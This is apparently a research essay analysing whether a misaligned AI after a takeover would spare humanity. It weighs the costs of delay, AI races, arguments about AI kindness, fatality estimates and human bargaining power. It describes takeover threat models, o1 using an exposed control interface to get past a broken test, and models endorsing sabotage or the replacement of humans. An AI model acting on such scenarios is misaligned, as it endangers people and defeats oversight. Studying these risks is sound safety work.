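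These small fractions are still large amounts in absolute terms. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still a whole galaxy, and that an AI that mildly preferred a living Earth might want the galaxy more. A month's delay alone would lose about a third of one of Ord's galaxies, or the starlight of 1.6 billion Suns (own calculation). Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of caring is a willingness to give up a set fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be, and agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would not have it.

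### Impatience

The calculation so far assumes that the AI values a galaxy settled in a billion years as much as one settled tomorrow. People usually prefer sooner to later, and economists express this as a discount rate, the amount by which a thing loses value for each year of waiting. At a discount rate r per year, a month's delay costs the fraction

1 − e^(−r/12)

of everything the AI hopes to gain. At 4%, an ordinary rate for human investments, that comes to 0.33%, some 220 million times the loss of galaxies. The table shows how quickly the price rises with impatience, and how long a delay the AI could afford if it would give up a billionth of its resources (own calculations).

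| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay | Delay that a billionth pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 5.5 years |
| 0.0001% | 8 × 10^-8 | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 8 × 10^-5 | 32 seconds |
| 4% | 3.3 × 10^-3 | 0.8 seconds |

Impatience also shrinks the total that Earth is compared with. At a discount rate of 4% a year, something a century away is worth about 2% of what it would be worth today, and a galaxy millions of years away is worth practically nothing. The AI would care about little beyond its first few decades in the solar system, and in the earliest of them, Earth would be the best source of nearly everything it needed.

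Greenblatt's argument that a little concern for people is enough has an exception for AIs that discount the future so heavily that a month's delay would lose much more than one part in a million of the value. Losing one part in a million each month corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year, at which value halves in 58,000 years (own calculation). An AI at that threshold would be extraordinarily patient by human standards, so the exception covers far more than greedy or short-sighted AIs. But Greenblatt also notes that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An AI in a hurry gains less from a slow conquest and has more reason to accept a deal with humans.

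Danger, like impatience, can make delay matter more to the AI. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each month that a war or an accident would ruin its plans before its probes left, the AI would lose an expected millionth of everything by delaying a month, about 66,000 times what it would lose from galaxies moving out of reach (own calculation). Ord argues, however, that waiting is worthwhile if it makes a launch even slightly safer. An AI might therefore delay for far longer than a month for its own sake.

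Even an impatient AI might need little kindness to save people if it could do so with hardly any delay. Christiano mentions letting people live in an unpleasant environment for a while, or freezing them and reviving them later.

### Races between AIs

An AI with competitors could also lose a lot by delaying. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries, each doubling every five days, and one holds back for 33 days to protect Earth. Its rival's industry would then be about a hundred times larger. If they divided the galaxies in proportion to the size of their industries, the AI that held back would get about 1% of them instead of half. If both held back for the same 33 days, each would still get half, and together they would lose less than two parts in 100 billion (own calculations).

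In a race, the share an AI loses by holding back depends on how many doublings it gives up. Faster growth reduces the loss for an AI with no rivals, because it catches up sooner, but doesn't help one in a race, because its rival is growing just as fast. If the delay is only a month, an AI in a race loses less when growth is slow. With industry that doubles once a year, a month's restraint would reduce its share from 50% to 48.6% (own calculation).

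Greenblatt makes another exception for AIs that cannot coordinate and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by keeping humans alive. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, which might need to build quickly or seize resources from people to win. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage before one developed. On his view the danger comes from that AI's indifference, whereas the conflict Christiano describes could kill humanity even if every AI would rather have spared Earth.

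The AIs would have a strong shared interest in agreeing to wait, since as a group they would lose almost nothing by it. They would need a way to check that none of them was building in secret, such as Consensus-1, which the two AIs in *AI 2027* create to enforce their treaty. Even with such a check, each would be strongly tempted to cheat, because a month of secret growth at a five-day doubling time is enough to win almost everything.

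Greenblatt's remaining exception could occur even without time pressure or rivals. An AI might care slightly about people but never act on it, as human organisations often fail to do very low-priority things that would take few resources and have little to do with their main work. A superintelligence should be better organised than that, and Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely. Overall, Greenblatt put the chance that a small amount of concern would fail to protect people from industrial expansion at about 20%. Greenblatt also put the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large part of humanity after a takeover at about 25%, and later raised it to perhaps 35% on reflection.

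### Ships, chips and human hands

All these estimates assume that machines could multiply quickly once they had taken over. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, disputes this in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, a LessWrong post from November. Kaveh accepts that a superintelligence is possible but argues that people who predict extinction treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always wins. In Kaveh's view, moving enough material around the globe for a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the machines. Kaveh mainly criticises the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

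geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, gives examples from manufacturing. The name is that of the engineer George Hotz, whose company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a phone. Parts arrive wrong or fail after twenty minutes, a boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make, none of which more intelligence would change. If an industry could not double faster than it could make its chips, a hundredfold smaller seed would cost it about 20 months, or a third of a billionth of the reachable volume (own calculation).

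Forethought's starting estimate already includes such delays, since it is based partly on what today's factories achieve. In a year, American manufacturing adds value equal to about half of what its machines and buildings are worth, so if all of that went into more factories, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Kaveh and geohot's real dispute is over whether doublings would then shrink to weeks or days. Forethought relies on experience curves, which measure how costs fall as production grows, and estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Small machines can copy themselves in days, as living things do, but nobody has yet built a self-copying machine that could run a mine or a chip factory. The logistics argument is therefore strong against extinction by 2030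 but weak against "probably ever", since a slow start only postpones the fast growth unless something stops it altogether.

Slow growth has mixed effects for people on Earth. It lengthens each doubling, which raises the cost of sparing the planet to slightly above a billionth at one doubling a year. But it also leaves the AI dependent on people for longer. Forethought expects automation to begin with a phase in which AI directs human workers, because robots cannot yet do the work, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. The AI would then have a practical reason to keep Earth fit for its workers, but only until it had enough robots to replace them.

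## Whether an AI would pay a small price

A patient superintelligence that spared Earth would probably give up between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could ever have. Whether it would accept that loss depends on what it wants. The people who have argued about this longest disagree over whether some AI would always want more energy, whether training would leave AIs with a trace of concern for people, what an AI with that trace would do, and whether the concern would last as the AI grew more capable.

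### The Arnault comparison

The hopeful argument usually starts from Earth's small size. Kornetzke (2026) writes in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that Earth is a tiny source of matter and energy in a solar system full of asteroids, planets and moons, so a machine that found Earth a problem would have little reason to stay. Kornetzke takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but sees no obvious step from "far more intelligent than us" to "will exterminate us".

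Yudkowsky answers this kind of argument with a comparison to Bernard Arnault in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would never miss $77, but he doesn't send it to whoever asks. He could spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, Yudkowsky writes, but that depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on the size of his fortune. An AI that left a hole in its swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less for everything else it wanted. Sunlight reaching Earth would be a reason to leave the hole only if the AI cared about something there.

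The size of the solar system would also matter little to an AI that cared about people. Human bodies together run on 800 billion watts, about one part in 210,000 of the sunlight that strikes Earth (own calculation), so such an AI could keep everyone alive in a far smaller solar system.

Yudkowsky limits the comparison to that single step in the argument. He does not deny that Arnault has done some good, and he treats whether AIs will care about people as a separate, longer argument. He complains that people switch between the two arguments. When told that the solar system's size protects nobody, they reply that AIs will love humans the way parents love their children, and when told that such love is not automatic, they return to the size of the solar system.

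Critics have mostly attacked the example. One reader put Arnault's charitable giving at around $100 million, which is 0.06% of $170 billion and more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that if Arnault spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend it on. Another reader noted that Arnault refuses strangers partly because there are so many. Sending $77 to everyone alive would take $616 billion, 3.6 times his fortune (own calculations), whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. A sceptic replied that a much later AI might refuse humanity because every obsolete AI built in between would then want a planet too.

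The best of these objections changes the request. Suppose Arnault had taken over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and built it into a business worth billions. The founder now asks for the same $77 a year as a pension. Most people would expect Arnault to pay, and humans are in the founder's position because they are asking to keep sunlight they already have. This objection weakens the comparison as a prediction about Arnault, but the argument from size still fails, because Arnault would pay out of some sense of fairness, and an AI would need its own motive to leave humans their sunlight.

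### Whether an AI could have enough

Earth would be in little danger from a Dyson swarm if every superintelligence used a few billion watts and then stopped. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for doubting this is that developers would keep building new AIs. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its developer would call it a failure and build another. If that developer gave up, a dozen competitors would carry on. One AI being content with little would therefore not protect people from the next. Even if each new superintelligence had an independent 90% chance of being content, there would be only a 12% chance that the first twenty all were (own calculation).

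Yudkowsky also argues that the training that makes AIs useful makes them relentless. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a piece of software and read a hidden string of text. The software had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and launched a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, which taught it to notice errors, back up and try another approach. Yudkowsky knows of no equally simple way to train a model that can solve hard problems but is willing to stop at a broken server. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish defends every pawn without any passion for chess, because searching for winning positions involves defending pawns.

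These examples show persistence, which is different from wanting without limit. o1 stopped once it had the text, and Stockfish doesn't try to get more electricity. Yudkowsky makes two more technical claims to get from persistence to unlimited wants. The first is that goals covering the whole world are simpler than goals with neat limits on space, time and effort. The second is that a mind shaped by trial and error might have a hundred assorted goals, and if more energy could always serve even one of them slightly better, that would be reason enough to enclose the Sun.

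The other claim is that a satisficer, an agent that aims for "good enough" instead of the most possible, might build a machine that pursues the most possible, because doing so would also reach "good enough" and might take the least effort. A satisficer's goal neither forbids nor requires this, and a contented AI would have a reason not to do it, since the machine might end up taking its solar panel. The claim shows that contentment is a poor guarantee against expansion, but it doesn't establish how often that guarantee would fail.

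In his Redwood Research notes on fatalities, Greenblatt allows that AIs might not want to expand rapidly, perhaps because they dislike change. He thinks this would raise people's chances of survival only a little. If several AIs held power and some wanted to expand, they would do so unless the others coordinated against it or fought it. An AI that didn't want to expand might also kill people as a side effect of its other plans. Not wanting to expand would help most if a single AI held all the power, since it could also stop anyone from building a successor that did. It might need only a modest police force to do this, and could leave most of the sunlight alone.

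Yudkowsky's strongest reason is the argument about competition. He sees no natural course of AI development that yields only easygoing superintelligences, so he thinks the answer would have to look like an international treaty that shuts down superintelligence development everywhere.

### One part in a trillion

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people would use them for their atoms. In a long exchange with Soares on LessWrong in 2023, he disputed that anyone could be so sure an AI would lack this concern. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can give nothing back. He thinks it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what existing weak agents want. As he read them, Soares and Yudkowsky put about 90% on an AI spending less than a trillionth, at least a million times less than his lower bound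 for humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

A single observation can greatly change a confident estimate. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one mind in a thousand is kind, and gives a 1% chance that half of all minds are. Meeting a kind mind is 500 times more likely if kindness is common, so meeting one should raise that 1% to about 83% (own calculation). One objection is that humans chose to ask about kindness because they happen to have it. Christiano answers that any species building a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it, whether or not the species itself was kind. The objection would be fair if humans had asked whether their AI would enjoy art.

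The calculation still assumes that AIs are drawn from the same pool as humans, which Yudkowsky denies. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents, such as people having to trade favours, being unable to track every debt exactly, and using empathy to predict one another. Yudkowsky infers that other evolved species would rarely be kind and AIs practically never. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If kindness is the sum of ten separate influences, their variations partly cancel out, and the total varies only about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single influence would (own calculation, 1/√10). Other species would have their own ten accidents and should usually end up near the average. Having many independent routes to kindness also makes it harder to argue that human kindness was a fluke.

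Training could also make an AI kind, since developers train models to imitate people, who are known to be kind, and to behave in ways people like. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to lead to a distorted substitute for kindness once the AI leaves the conditions of its training, much as evolution produced people who like ice cream and use condoms. Christiano calls this inconsistent, because weaker pressures gave humans a kindness that extends well beyond the relatives and neighbours it evolved for.

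Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped people's motives when they were not very clever, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept working on them as they got smarter. Developers do keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. He doubts that this would remove kindness unless training penalized it, but agrees that enough training on cases where kindness was a serious liability would eventually remove it.

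Christiano also expects messy values to make kindness more likely. If an AI's values had a thousand independent pieces, each with a 1% chance of involving concern for weaker beings, the chance that none did would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the pieces all came from the same training pressures, so that either all of them involved such concern or none did, the chance would be 99% (own calculations). Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Given Christiano's argument, 90% confidence that an AI would have no kindness looks unjustified, but he does not claim that kindness is likely, and he allows that its probability might be 50% or somewhat lower.

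### Many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares accepts that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to fulfil existing people's wishes "in precisely the right way", they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that it would find that way, and calls the trait "pseudokindness" to avoid assuming that it would. If an AI simply granted wishes, only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might give people what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. Helping a baby get what it wants raises the question of whether to let it grow up. Soares thinks that most versions of caring about weak agents would leave people dead or changed beyond recognition.

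He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of all the fish for $5, he might do it, but not if the same $5 could give them satisfying lives in which they also grew wiser and learned the meaning of friendship. Even a cause that needs few resources may get nothing if a similar but better one could use them. Instead of giving humans a trillionth of its resources, an AI might give that share to human-like beings it preferred.

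Christiano replies that ordinary people who learned their help was unwelcome would try helping in another way. They would ask the creatures what they wanted, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not murder them. Some unreflective utilitarians might impose a supposed improvement that its recipients considered as bad as death, but he thinks this is peculiar to utilitarians. An AI that respects people's autonomy can avoid killing them without first working out their ideal wishes.

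Soares then described a subtler failure, in which creatures whose preferences are not very consistent might approve each step of a change and end up somewhere they would have refused at the start. He compared this to teenagers with foolish philosophies who get the power to commit to them for life. Christiano kept to the narrower question of whether people would consider the outcome as bad as death. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an unfriendly AI would warp existing people instead of killing them.

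By that stage, Christiano and Soares were partly judging different things. Christiano was asking whether people would survive, and Soares was asking whether their future would be good by their own standards. Both could be right, and a partition that guaranteed humans their planet would not prevent the outcome Soares describes.

### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suspects that an AI that starts out kind would not keep a coherent concept of kindness as it thought harder about what kindness means. Habryka expects its conclusions to depend on small differences in its starting point. It might decide that it had no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. A language model's ideal human might be something much better than a person at producing internet text. Habryka can imagine reaching a similar view and no longer giving special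 weight to the creatures that happened to exist in 2022.

Christiano points out that this is mostly a prediction about humans, and that normal people would find it hard to believe. He does not think people given enough time to reflect would stamp out 99% of their kindness to existing beings. His argument is stronger than he claims, because a 99% loss would still leave more than a hundred-millionth of humanity's resources going to kindness. That is at least ten times the billionth at the top of his range for what an AI would lose by sparing people (own calculation). Reflection would have to destroy all but a millionth of human kindness to reduce that share to a trillionth.

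Habryka would not accept that this is a matter of amounts. Christiano described the mind in question as putting efficiency above kindness, and Habryka rejected that description because such a mind would believe it was being kinder by ignoring who was already alive. Concepts such as "agent", "existing" and "preference" might turn out to be confused, and the original concern might then no longer refer to humans at all. In that case humans would lose everything, however generous the AI was. Christiano's only direct answer is that people's own ideas of decency have not so far broken down in this way, but people have never had the power to rebuild themselves and everyone else.

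### A slight preference or a slight share

Greenblatt's notes prompted a related argument in 2025. The reader who objected that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still a whole galaxy called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about something will spend a slight share of its resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. By this argument, the AI would likewise choose only galaxies.

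The disagreement becomes clearer with a little algebra (own calculation). Let R be everything the AI could have, c the fraction it loses by sparing Earth, and k the value it puts on sparing Earth. If each extra galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, it spares Earth only when

k > cR

and if the value of resources grows as their logarithm, it spares Earth when

k > ln R − ln(R(1 − c)) ≈ c

The second condition does not depend on R. An AI with logarithmic tastes and just enough concern for Earth when it could own only the Sun would still have enough if it found that it could own four billion galaxies. The galaxy-counting AI's concern would need to grow in proportion to its wealth, by a factor of about 10^21 on these figures.

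Greenblatt replies that he means a willingness to give up a set fraction of resources, which does not assume that extra resources lose their value. He thinks this is a natural way to care. He says even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Christiano describes a mind that resembles an economy of many smaller agents, where the kind ones control a small share of the resources, which would have the same effect.

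The reader found such fixed budgets plausible in people and committees, but less so in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method used for o1. Another objector thought a superintelligence so insensitive to scale would lose much of its general ability. That seems too strong, since people who reason precisely about large numbers at work still have fixed commitments elsewhere. Training penalizes errors of scale on the tasks it includes, and none of those tasks involves allocating a galaxy.

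One commenter estimated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping a person alive. A kilogram of matter might one day perform 10^35 operations a second, and a person with modest surroundings might need 8,000 kg. Each second of that person's life would then displace about 10^39 operations, which would have taken all the computers existing at the time some three billion years. The commenter concluded that no biological humans would remain after a hostile takeover. Yet 8,000 kg for each of eight billion people comes to about a fifth of a billionth of Mercury's mass (own calculation). Whether the loss looks prohibitive or negligible to an AI therefore depends on whether it measures the loss in operations or as a share of its resources.

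Another objection is that even an AI that divides its resources into shares might have an enormous number of other causes it likes at least as much as humanity. Each would have a claim on the budget, and a delay to save Earth might take more than humanity's share. The objector also thought an AI might decide the best use of each solar system separately and never choose to use one for people. Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI reserving part of its budget for humanity, and he has given reasons why that is possible but little to show that it is usual.

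### Small cruelties

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of human kindness would not also have picked up a taste for watching enemies suffer or for exercising arbitrary power. Given that possibility, Dai might prefer, from a purely selfish point of view, that a misaligned AI killed everyone. Dai also feared that readers would see "50% death" and assume that the other half was a small utopia.

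If an AI's messy values consisted of a thousand independent pieces, each with a 1% chance of being kind and a 1% chance of being cruel, they would almost certainly include some of both (own calculation), which supports the worry. The outcome would then depend on which pieces were stronger and whether the AI could act on both.

Christiano agrees that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and counts this among the reasons for his 50% estimate. He thinks spite is much less likely to arise in AIs than in humans, because it helped some of our ancestors but wouldn't help a model during training. If a model learned to make threats, he would expect it to do so as a means to something else. Dai suggested two ways spite might still arise, both of which developers could plausibly try. They might train AIs against one another to make them competitive, or try to teach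 them a sense of justice that came with a wish to punish.

Distorted goodwill might be more common than cruelty. An AI might want to make Earth more beautiful, speed up its economy, fill it with intelligent life, or create endless rewarding work for a personal assistant, and kill Earth's inhabitants in the process. Greenblatt replies that an AI could transform the planet in such ways and still use few resources to keep people alive elsewhere. He puts the chance that AIs would kill many people after a takeover because they actively wanted to, or wanted to do something equivalent to them, at 8%, and the chance that this would cause extinction at 4%.

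### What present AIs can show

Much of the dispute concerns facts about trained minds, some of which researchers can now examine. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the future of AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. They agreed more than Patel had expected. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagreed on an important point, which was how well future AIs would treat people they far outnumbered and outthought, and how much it matters that current AIs "seem to be pretty nice". They also discussed whether AIs would become less nice as they grew more powerful.

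The decent behaviour of current models is real evidence that training can give a model habits of consideration. This bears on Christiano's claim, since ten years ago nobody could have pointed to a kind mind that evolution did not make. That behaviour is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it controlled the Sun. Developers train models while people hold all the power, so treating people well benefits a model whether or not it cares about them, and observers see the same conduct in both cases.

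The premises differ in how far anyone can test them before an AI has that kind of power.

| Premise | Kind of question | What bears on it now |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing Earth loses the AI something | Physics | Calculations of light, matter and delay |
| Some AI will always want more | Partly empirical | Persistence in tests; rivalry between developers |
| Trained AIs have a trace of concern for weaker beings | Empirical | Human kindness; the conduct of present AIs |
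| The concern works as a share of resources | Empirical | People behave both ways; tests could vary what is at stake |
| It respects what people themselves want | Empirical, once someone has defined "want" | Stated preferences of present AIs |
| It outweighs any harmful preference | Empirical | Little reward for spite in training |
| It survives reflection and great power | Empirical, but only after the event | No direct evidence |

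In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (2026), Hans Gundlach began to study whether AIs respect what people want by asking several companies' models about running an AI laboratory, spending charitable funds and the distant future. The models gave surprisingly similar answers, and they seemed fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replaced biological humans, in some cases involuntarily. They would also generally let humans hand decisions to AIs in return for large enough gains in well-being. They mostly refused deals with rogue AIs, although some endorsed sabotage to prevent what they saw as an AI threat.

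An involuntary replacement that increases total well-being is close to what Soares and Habryka feared, and it fails Christiano's test because people do not want it. But the study is limited: Gundlach spent about two weeks on it, relied on AI to write the code, designed it to run for under $20, and has not yet tested whether the answers are robust. Models' answers to hypothetical questions also reveal little about how they would act. Still, models that readily talk of replacing people are poor evidence that AIs would reliably have a trace of the right sort of kindness.

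Researchers could test the peach-and-apple question in the same way, by offering a model the chance to protect a weaker party at a fixed fraction of its budget and then raising the budget a millionfold. A model that kept paying would fit Greenblatt's description, and one that stopped would fit the reader's. Researchers would learn something about today's models, and if the results held as models grew more capable, they would be a better guide to later models than an analogy with a billionaire.

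### How many people would die

In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years. He claims that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Estimates of deaths if AIs take over therefore have to be separate from estimates of whether they will take over.

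Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He attributed less than half of that to indifference and the rest to conflict during the takeover, AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate, AIs in too much of a hurry to wait, and AIs with plans for people that people would not survive. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. Multiplying 10% by 50% gives roughly a 5% chance that billions die in a takeover that begins within a year (own calculation, which assumes that he would still give the 50%).

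In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would fail. Together these imply about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He gave a 30% chance that the motive would be large, meaning more than a thousandth of the AI's concerns, and a large motive would probably overcome most of the obstacles. He estimated that industrial expansion would lead to extinction in 15% of takeovers. The takeover itself might kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Including AIs that want people dead, he put the total chance of extinction at about 25%, with about half of humanity dying on average. He counts as death any alteration that turns people into someone else without their consent.

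The 85% depends heavily on others offering the AI something in return for sparing people. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people, and about a 75% chance that outside incentives would be enough, if the AI responded to them and nobody outbid them. If the two were independent, at least one would be present 84% of the time (own calculation), close to the original 85%. Someone who accepted the 35% but rejected the prospect of trade should think that AIs would usually lack the motive to spare people.

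Greenblatt's critics worry most about the takeover. They argue that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that releasing a lethal virus would simplify the rest of its plans. Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and argues that mass killing early on would provoke a stronger response than a patient AI needs to risk. One reader replied that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule. This makes coups a weak guide to an AI's motives, though they are a better guide to the danger of provoking resistance. Both sides agree that a less dominant AI would be more likely to kill people, so the AI that could most easily ignore humans might kill the fewest while taking control.

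In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans beginning to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to finish them off. Defences also tend to hold until they fail all at once, as hospitals do in a pandemic. Most airliner accidents likewise kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard and few kill around half the passengers. Levin also expects some hostile AIs to be irrational, since AIs that defy people today often do so in a confused or theatrically malicious state. Such an AI would not be comparing what it gives up by sparing Earth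 with the galaxies it could have.

Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, against Greenblatt's half. The 89% can be recovered from the other figures by supposing that people lose control only in the 29% and the 8%, and that half of humanity dies on average in the 8%:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

On that reading, no successful takeover kills fewer than 1% of people (own calculation). Greenblatt and Christiano think that peaceful takeovers, in which an AI gains control and lets nearly everyone live, make up a large share of possible outcomes. Levin's argument about resistance is a reason to think such takeovers are less likely if people see the danger in time, but it is weak if an AI takes power before anyone has a reason to fight.

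## Whether humans could trade or bargain for a share

An AI that did not care about people might still leave them a share if it gained by doing so. Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would survive a takeover depend heavily on such incentives. People could provide the incentive through their work or the damage they could do, or it could come from civilisations that have never met the AI.

### Selling labour

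The economist David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Each should specialise in its comparative advantage, meaning whatever it gives up least to make. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch.

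| Arrangement | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each country makes everything it eats | 26 | 50 |
| Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Making one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Freedonia therefore saves an hour by buying hot dogs from Sylvania, even though Sylvania is slower at making both.

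In the hopeful view, an AI is like Freedonia and humanity is like Sylvania. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade for property within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them. He thinks such AIs could leave people better off because specialisation makes both sides richer.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes the workers exist. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania, and it might save many more by taking Sylvania's fields. Ricardo compared trade only with no trade, not with conquest. A selfish AI would leave a worker alone only if the work was worth more to it than what it could make from the land and light that keep the worker alive.

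Energy gives a rough idea of how demanding that condition is. Growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of light. Solar panels that were 25% efficient would turn the same light into 2.5 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run 25 of the 100-watt robots in Forethought's scenario around the clock, or 75 eight-hour shifts a day. If a robot did as much in a shift as a person, the AI would offer at most a seventy-fifth of the light needed to feed a worker that day in exchange for a day's work. For eight billion workers, that comes to about 10^12 watts of sunlight, or 3 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output (own calculations, leaving out the energy needed to build the robots).

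This has already happened to horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived but no longer earned enough to cover their hay. According to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe.

Unlike horses, people own land and shares, so they could survive even if their wages were too low to live on. *AGI will not make labor worthless* relies on this in its optimistic case, in which people control the wealth that automation creates and spend it on human pursuits. One commenter replied that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough to eat. Ownership could make up the difference only if the AI respected people's property rights, and Ricardo's argument gives no reason to expect that.

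The better argument for human labour is that an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on work people can do. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) suggests that an AI could be better than people at mining and still hire them as miners, so that it could work on nanomachines and interstellar engineering instead. This makes sense while chips are scarce and sunlight is plentiful, but not once the AI can turn sunlight into chips and robots in bulk, because growing the miners' food would then use light that could have powered more chips and robots.

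Selling something other than labour runs into a similar limit. Yudkowsky notes that Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he wanted it and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Trade could therefore support most of humanity while AIs still needed people for physical work, but almost nobody after robots replaced them.

### Making a war expensive

People who could not earn their keep might still be too dangerous to rob. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from the study of international relations. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the pot whoever wins. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so the most it would concede to humans is

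1 − p(1 − d)

Humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from the war and should refuse anything less. Since war destroys something, there is always a deal both sides should prefer to fighting. The table shows how the range of such deals moves as the AI gets stronger and can win with less damage. The first row uses the odds and damage from Goldstein's example, and the other rows are illustrations (own calculations).

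| AI's chance of winning | Part of the pot destroyed | Least humans should accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| All but one in a billion | One part in a billion | One part in a billion | Two parts in a billion |

The most that humans could bargain for is set by the AI's risk of losing a conflict plus the damage it would suffer while winning. Both shrink as its power grows. A superintelligence that released a pathogen or ruined a few harvests would use far fewer resources than people need to live on. Humans could threaten to destroy what they hold, but even every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage to make an AI with widely scattered machines bargain. Goldstein restricts the model to AIs of roughly human power because a far more powerful AI would have no reason to bargain.

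The share of available resources that people need also shrinks, but later. While the AI is confined to Earth, it has only Earth's resources to divide. Eight billion people living as densely as in Bangladesh, at 1,300 per square kilometre, would take up about 4% of the land (own calculation), and their farms now cover about a third of it. An AI that had a 99.9% chance of winning and expected fighting to cause 1% damage would concede 1.1%. Once it had built a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, leaving a moving gap for Earth's sunlight would take far less than that. The dangerous period is therefore when the AI can already win easily but has not yet expanded beyond Earth, because human land and industry are then a large part of everything it can use.

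This reasoning changes if the AI cares about the distant future, because it could then lose every galaxy it hopes to reach. Avoiding a one-in-a-thousand risk of defeat would be worth giving up a thousandth of them, or about four million galaxies. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure to trade with partly misaligned AIs, includes an example in which an AI that would almost certainly win offers humans 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the risk of a fight.

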